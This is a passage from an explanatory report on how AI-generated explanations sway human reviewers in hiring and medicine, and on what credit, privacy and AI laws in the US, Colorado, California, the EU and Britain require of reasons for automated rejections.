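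Anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees, could produce this result. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) warns that a score on a recruiter's screen can anchor reviewers, and that they may put their effort into confirming it. But anchoring can't fully explain the hiring experiment with Gemini, because participants had committed to their own answer before they saw the model's.

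Fluent writing is a more likely explanation there. People often explain things less clearly when they are unsure, so a listener can reasonably treat a clear explanation as a sign of a good answer. Khanna and colleagues argue that this inference fails with language models, which write just as convincingly when they are wrong. In the innovation study, evaluators followed the AI more often when its rationale was persuasive and consistent across criteria. Good organization may likewise have swayed the clinician who preferred VERDICT's explanations.

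Longer or more forceful explanations don't necessarily influence readers more. In the hiring experiment, brief reasoning increased agreement about as much as extensive reasoning. Marusich and colleagues found that extremely persuasive explanations raised reliance less than neutral ones, perhaps because readers found the exaggerated language suspicious. A competent-looking paragraph, which most systems produce, may be enough to influence readers.

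Time pressure probably makes all this worse, but the experiments on matching documents and screening résumés don't measure its effect. Participants had three minutes per question in one and four minutes per scenario in the other, and neither study gave anyone longer for comparison.

### Source passages beside claims

Putting a source passage beside each claim should make checking easier, and participants in the job-matching interviews asked for this. The document-matching experiment is the best evidence for it, because it randomly assigned people to see relevant passages or none.

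In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered dermatology questions, saw a language model's answer with its sources, and judged whether each source supported the answer. They could then revise their own answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Across 736 decisions, they corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

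| Situation | Physician saw a supporting source | Physician saw none |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, model right: adopted the model's answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Physician right, model wrong: kept own answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

The physicians used the sources to decide when to trust the model. But when they thought a source supported a wrong answer, they gave up their own correct answer in 15 of 23 cases. That is a small sample, and the wrong answers in it may have been unusually plausible. All the physicians saw citations, so the study can't show whether they would have done better or worse without them.

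### Runners-up and reasons against

Showing the next-best option might remind a reader that the choice was close. Khanna and colleagues tested a version of this by showing some students one recommended drug and others the top two with probabilities, such as 70% and 30%. When the advice was wrong, adding an explanation lowered accuracy by 3.1 points with the single recommendation and by 6.6 points with the top two. In the published example, the explanation discussed the merits of both drugs and then argued for the first. The researchers suggest that this kind of argument replaces the doubt expressed by the probabilities with false certainty.

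The result is a reason for caution about that combination, but it doesn't show that naming a runner-up is harmful by itself. It also concerns cases with only one correct prescription, whereas a recruiter may have several suitable applicants and can interview more than one.

*Humble AI in the real-world* (2025) describes a prototype that shows recruiters a second table of candidates whose rank is especially uncertain and lets them choose how many of these candidates to see. The paper's ranking tests measure how stable the order is when the scores are noisy, not whether recruiters make better choices with the extra table.

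Reasons against the recommended candidate could serve a similar purpose. The contrastive explanations that list a lower-ranked candidate's advantages take this approach, but their designers have not tested them with recruiters. A list of weaknesses might also persuade readers that the system had weighed everything, so a test would have to measure how many bad recommendations readers reject, as well as whether they find the list balanced.

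### Judging before seeing the recommendation

A reviewer can also record a decision before seeing the system's. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) describes a large study by Green and Chen in which judging first improved the joint performance of people and AI, but calls the overall evidence unclear. In both the hiring experiment with Gemini and the study of physicians, people judged first and many still gave up correct answers, so the procedure doesn't prevent over-reliance. Neither study included a group that saw the AI's answer first, so they can't show how much judging first reduces over-reliance.

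Judging applicants before seeing the ranking also loses much of the time a shortlist saves, because recruiters have to read the CVs first. An employer could limit the extra reading by having recruiters do this for only a random sample of applicants, including some who missed the shortlist. Comparing their judgments with the system's would also show how often recruiters and the system disagree before either has influenced the other.

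## What the law requires of a reason

A rejected applicant often sees no reason unless the law requires one. Some laws require an employer only to announce that software ranks applicants. Others also require a general account of how the software works. *4 Colo. Code Regs. § 904-3-9.03*, a Colorado privacy rule, requires a plain-language explanation of the logic used in profiling people and of any human involvement. An employer could meet either requirement by giving all 290 applicants the same text. A few laws require the reasons for one person's result, and an employer can break those laws by leaving out a factor that drove the result.

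### The American credit rule

For decades, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, has required American lenders that refuse an application to state the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, requires that the reasons "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A lender can't leave out a principal reason because it looks odd, so if the age of the applicant's car lowered the score enough, the letter has to include it.

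This is close to requiring a faithful reason, but the lender doesn't have to explain how a factor counted, so "length of residence" is enough. It also doesn't have to show how much each factor mattered. The commentary suggests that listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant.

A lender's reasons must be specific. Under the regulation, as BankersOnline quotes it, a lender can't just say that the applicant fell short of "internal standards" or failed to reach a qualifying score. It also can't just tick the nearest reason on a standard form. For example, according to an appendix (in a CustomsMobile copy last checked for updates in August 2026), a lender that considers only references from banks must write "insufficient bank references", because "insufficient credit references" would be inaccurate.

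The commentary allows lenders to choose the reasons in more than one way. They can compare an applicant's score on each factor with the average for all applicants, or with the average for those who only just passed. If the employer's four candidates were loan applicants, D would be below the average for all four only on skills. But D is below B, who took the last place on the shortlist, on both skills and experience. A lender could therefore give D either one reason or two and still comply.

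Both comparisons require a separate score for each factor. An opaque model has no such scores, so the lender has to compute attributions, which can vary with the method. The commentary accepts any method whose results are "substantially similar" to those of the two comparisons, but it doesn't explain how to judge similarity for a model without separate scores.

Regulation B applies whether software or a person refuses the loan. If an application fails at the scoring stage, the reasons must come from the score. If it passes and a loan officer then refuses it, the reasons must come from what the officer reviewed. If the score is borderline and the application is refused after human review, the reasons must come from both stages. If one fact triggers an automatic refusal, as a kill question does in hiring, the lender must disclose that fact.

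### Withdrawn guidance on complex models

The CFPB explained in two circulars how these duties apply to complex models. The first, from 2022, dealt with refusals based on complex algorithms. The second, *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023), told lenders using artificial intelligence that they could not rely on the sample reasons in the bureau's forms if those reasons were inaccurate or too general.

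The bureau withdrew both circulars on May 12, 2025, along with dozens of unrelated documents. The CFPB's *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025) cites compliance burdens and a plan to reduce enforcement. It doesn't dispute the circulars' reading of Regulation B, and it describes the withdrawal as not necessarily final.

Such guidance was never binding, and the regulation and its commentary remain in force. A lender with an opaque model therefore has the same duty as before but is less likely to face a federal investigation. Applicants can still sue under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act.

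### New York City's bias audits

No general federal law gives rejected job applicants a similar right to reasons. New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, requires an employer to have an independent auditor test a hiring tool within the year before using it, and to publish a summary of the results. The employer must also tell applicants who live in the city, at least ten business days in advance, that it will use the tool and which qualifications and characteristics the tool will assess.

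The audit compares selection rates by sex and by race or ethnicity. If a tool shortlists 30% of men and 24% of women, the women's impact ratio is 0.24 / 0.30 = 0.80. The law sets no minimum ratio. The audit can reveal a difference between groups that doesn't appear in any individual reason, but it can't explain why a particular applicant was rejected.

Human review can exempt a tool from the law. The city's rules cover a score only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions from other sources, including people. A recruiter who treats the score as one of several equal considerations doesn't need the audit.

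### Colorado's statute and draft rules

Colorado may bring something like the credit standard into hiring. Its first AI law, from 2024, never took effect. The state moved the start date from February to June 30, 2026 (Lowenstein Sandler, *Colorado's AI Landscape*), and a federal court blocked enforcement on April 27 (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*). The governor signed a replacement on May 14, and it applies to decisions made from January 1, 2027. As of May, a pending lawsuit by the AI company xAI could delay that date (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*).

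The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, requires an employer to give notice before using the software. Within 30 days of a rejection, the employer must describe the decision and the software's role in plain language. Applicants can ask to correct inaccurate personal data but not a score or prediction. They can also ask for human review, which the employer must offer only "to the extent commercially reasonable". Only the attorney general can enforce these duties.

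The statute doesn't expressly require reasons. It leaves the details to rules that the attorney general must adopt by January 1, 2027. In a draft of August 11, the Colorado Attorney General (2026) proposed that employers state the principal reasons specifically and accurately. If a score was a principal reason, the letter would have to include it and the data behind it. If the software inferred an applicant's socioeconomic status from their job history and location, the letter would have to disclose the inference too.

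Under the same draft, an employer that can't accurately explain the principal reasons doesn't comply. Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions* concludes that employers can't use a tool for employment decisions in Colorado if its vendor can't supply those reasons. The accuracy requirement matters because a language model will always produce some reason. The draft doesn't specify a test of accuracy, such as changing the stated factor and rerunning the ranker.

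The statute covers a ranking that a person reviews if the ranking is more than a minor factor and affects the outcome. Influence on a reviewer is hard to prove, so an October 6 redraft of the rules presumes it if the reviewer saw an output about the applicant and the decision agreed with that output. *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), a letter for the US Chamber of Commerce, describes this presumption. An employer can rebut it with evidence from the time of the decision, for example that the reviewer independently examined substantial information.

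Crenshaw objects that the presumption confuses correlation with causation, because a careful reviewer may agree with the software for independent reasons. That objection holds for any single decision, but participants in the hiring experiments often followed recommendations, including biased ones. The employer is also much better placed than the applicant to record what the reviewer did, so a presumption that the employer can rebut seems reasonable.

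The law does little for patients whom software screens out of clinical trials, because it exempts drug companies' federally overseen clinical research and most decisions by Colorado hospitals, though not employment decisions. It covers university applicants, although universities can use their existing student-record procedures to give the notices.

### California's narrower trigger

California's rules on automated decisions also take effect on January 1, 2027. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) compares them with Colorado's. California's rules apply only to businesses above certain size or data-processing thresholds, and only when software makes a significant decision without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret the output, analyze it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. A recruiter who approves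 the top five names without opening their files wouldn't count as involved.

A covered employer must tell applicants beforehand which categories of information affect the output. On request, it must explain how the system processed the applicant's own information, including the parameters and the output, and how the employer used the result. This explanation goes beyond a general description, but the duty to provide it differs from a duty to list the principal reasons for a rejection.

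The rules also provide for an opt-out or a human appeal. According to Zweifel-Keegan, hiring tools can be exempt from this requirement if employers use them only to assess applicants' ability to do the job and the tools work without unlawful discrimination.

### Whether a match score is a consumer report

In a lawsuit filed in California in January 2026, two job applicants allege that Eightfold AI, a hiring software company, collects information about applicants from outside sources and sells employers scores for how well each applicant matches a job. They claim that these scores are consumer reports under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, the federal law that governs background checks. Eightfold denies scraping social media and says it uses data that candidates share or its customers provide.

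If the applicants are right, an employer who planned to reject someone even partly because of a score would first have to give that person a copy of the report and a summary of their rights. The applicant could then dispute errors, such as a missing skill. Human review wouldn't remove these duties. But the law wouldn't require the employer to explain which factors produced the score.

In 2024, the CFPB issued a circular that supported treating many algorithmic hiring scores as consumer reports. It withdrew that circular too in May 2025, leaving courts to interpret the statute without it.

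### The European right to an explanation

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. The Court of Justice explained what this means in *Dun and Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided on February 27, 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit assessment.

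The court ruled that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A complex formula would not be enough, because she had to be able to understand the explanation and use it to challenge the decision. The court suggested that it might be enough to give her a counterfactual reason, telling her how far different personal data would have changed the result. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must give it to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see. Colorado's statute, in contrast, lets an employer withhold a trade secret as long as it tells the applicant that it is doing so.

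The GDPR right applies most clearly to decisions made solely by automated means. But in its 2023 *SCHUFA* ruling, the EU Court of Justice treated a credit score as itself an automated decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it. A ranking may therefore be covered even if a recruiter signs off on it. It is unclear how often recruiters would have to depart from a hiring score for a court to find that they did not draw strongly on it.

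Article 86 of the EU's AI Act deals with human review more directly, because it applies even when a human makes the final choice. It covers significant decisions that an organization makes "on the basis of" output from a high-risk system, a category that includes software for filtering and evaluating job applicants. A person who believes such a decision harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights can ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

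The original date of application was August 2, 2026. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) mentions that EU bodies reached a political agreement in May 2026 to delay the Act. The new date for high-risk hiring systems is December 2, 2027. The European Commission's original proposal delayed the provisions that define high-risk systems but not Article 86. An applicant could argue that the right already exists, and an employer could answer that no hiring system is legally high-risk yet.

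In Britain, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 applies its main safeguards when a decision has no "meaningful human involvement". The employer must then give the applicant information about the decision and a way to contest it.

### One rejected applicant

Suppose an applicant scores 0.69 and the cutoff for an interview is 0.72. The rejection letter gives "limited experience" as the only reason. Rerunning the ranker shows that average experience would have raised the score to 0.75, and that a different home address alone would have raised it to 0.73. The stated reason is grounded in the CV, but it leaves out the effect of the address.

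This is how the letter would fare if the applicant asked for everything each rule allows and the employer added nothing:

| Rule | Is "limited experience" enough? | What is unsettled |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation B, if this were a loan | Probably not | Whether the smaller of two decisive factors is a principal reason |
| New York City | Yes, since it requires no reasons | Whether the advance notice had to list the address |
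| Colorado statute | Not alone; the employer must also describe the software's role | Whether that description has to include reasons |
| Colorado's August draft | No, if the address was a principal reason | The final wording |
| California, with no human involvement | No | How precisely the employer must describe the parameters |
| GDPR, if the decision counts as automated | Probably not | How much reliance on a score is too much |
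| AI Act, Article 86 | Probably not | When the right starts and what counts as a main element |

The table omits the Fair Credit Reporting Act because the Act would give the applicant a copy of the score, if the score is a consumer report, but no right to reasons.

Regulation B is the clearest standard, although it doesn't apply to jobs. The address had the second-largest negative effect and was enough by itself to change the decision, so a lender would struggle to argue that it was not a principal reason. If the address had lowered the applicant's score by only 0.01, leaving it out of the stated reasons would be much easier to defend.

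Under discrimination law, the employer could be liable if the ranker used the address as a proxy for race, even if the letter had disclosed that it used the address. In American discrimination cases, an inaccurate reason can also help an applicant argue that the employer was hiding the real one. Senate Bill 26-189 expressly preserves liability for discrimination, and complying with its notice rules is no defense.

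### Records for a later challenge

An employer can't check the address effect a year later if it kept only the letter. To answer a challenge, it needs these records:

| Record | What it makes possible |
|---|---|
| The application and the values the software extracted from it | Finding out whether the software misread the CV |
| Model version, prompt, settings and any weights | Rerunning the ranker as it was |
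| Scores, cutoff and the other applicants in the comparison, in their original order | Seeing how close the decision was and whether list order affected it |
| The stated reason, with the time and method of its creation | Checking whether it came before or after the score |
| Human changes, with the reviewer's name, reasons and the documents they opened | Showing whether the reviewer judged independently |

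Colorado's statute requires employers to keep the records needed to show compliance, such as version identifiers and change logs, for at least three years after a decision. California's employment discrimination regulations require employers to keep data from automated hiring systems for four years. The AI Act's minimum for a high-risk system's logs is only six months, so an employer who deletes them then may be unable to answer a later claim.

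A vendor may retire a rented language model before anyone complains. The employer should therefore do some tests at the time of the decision, by running original and edited applications repeatedly, and keep the results. Recording the reviewer's judgment before they see the score would also give better evidence of independence than a note written after a complaint.
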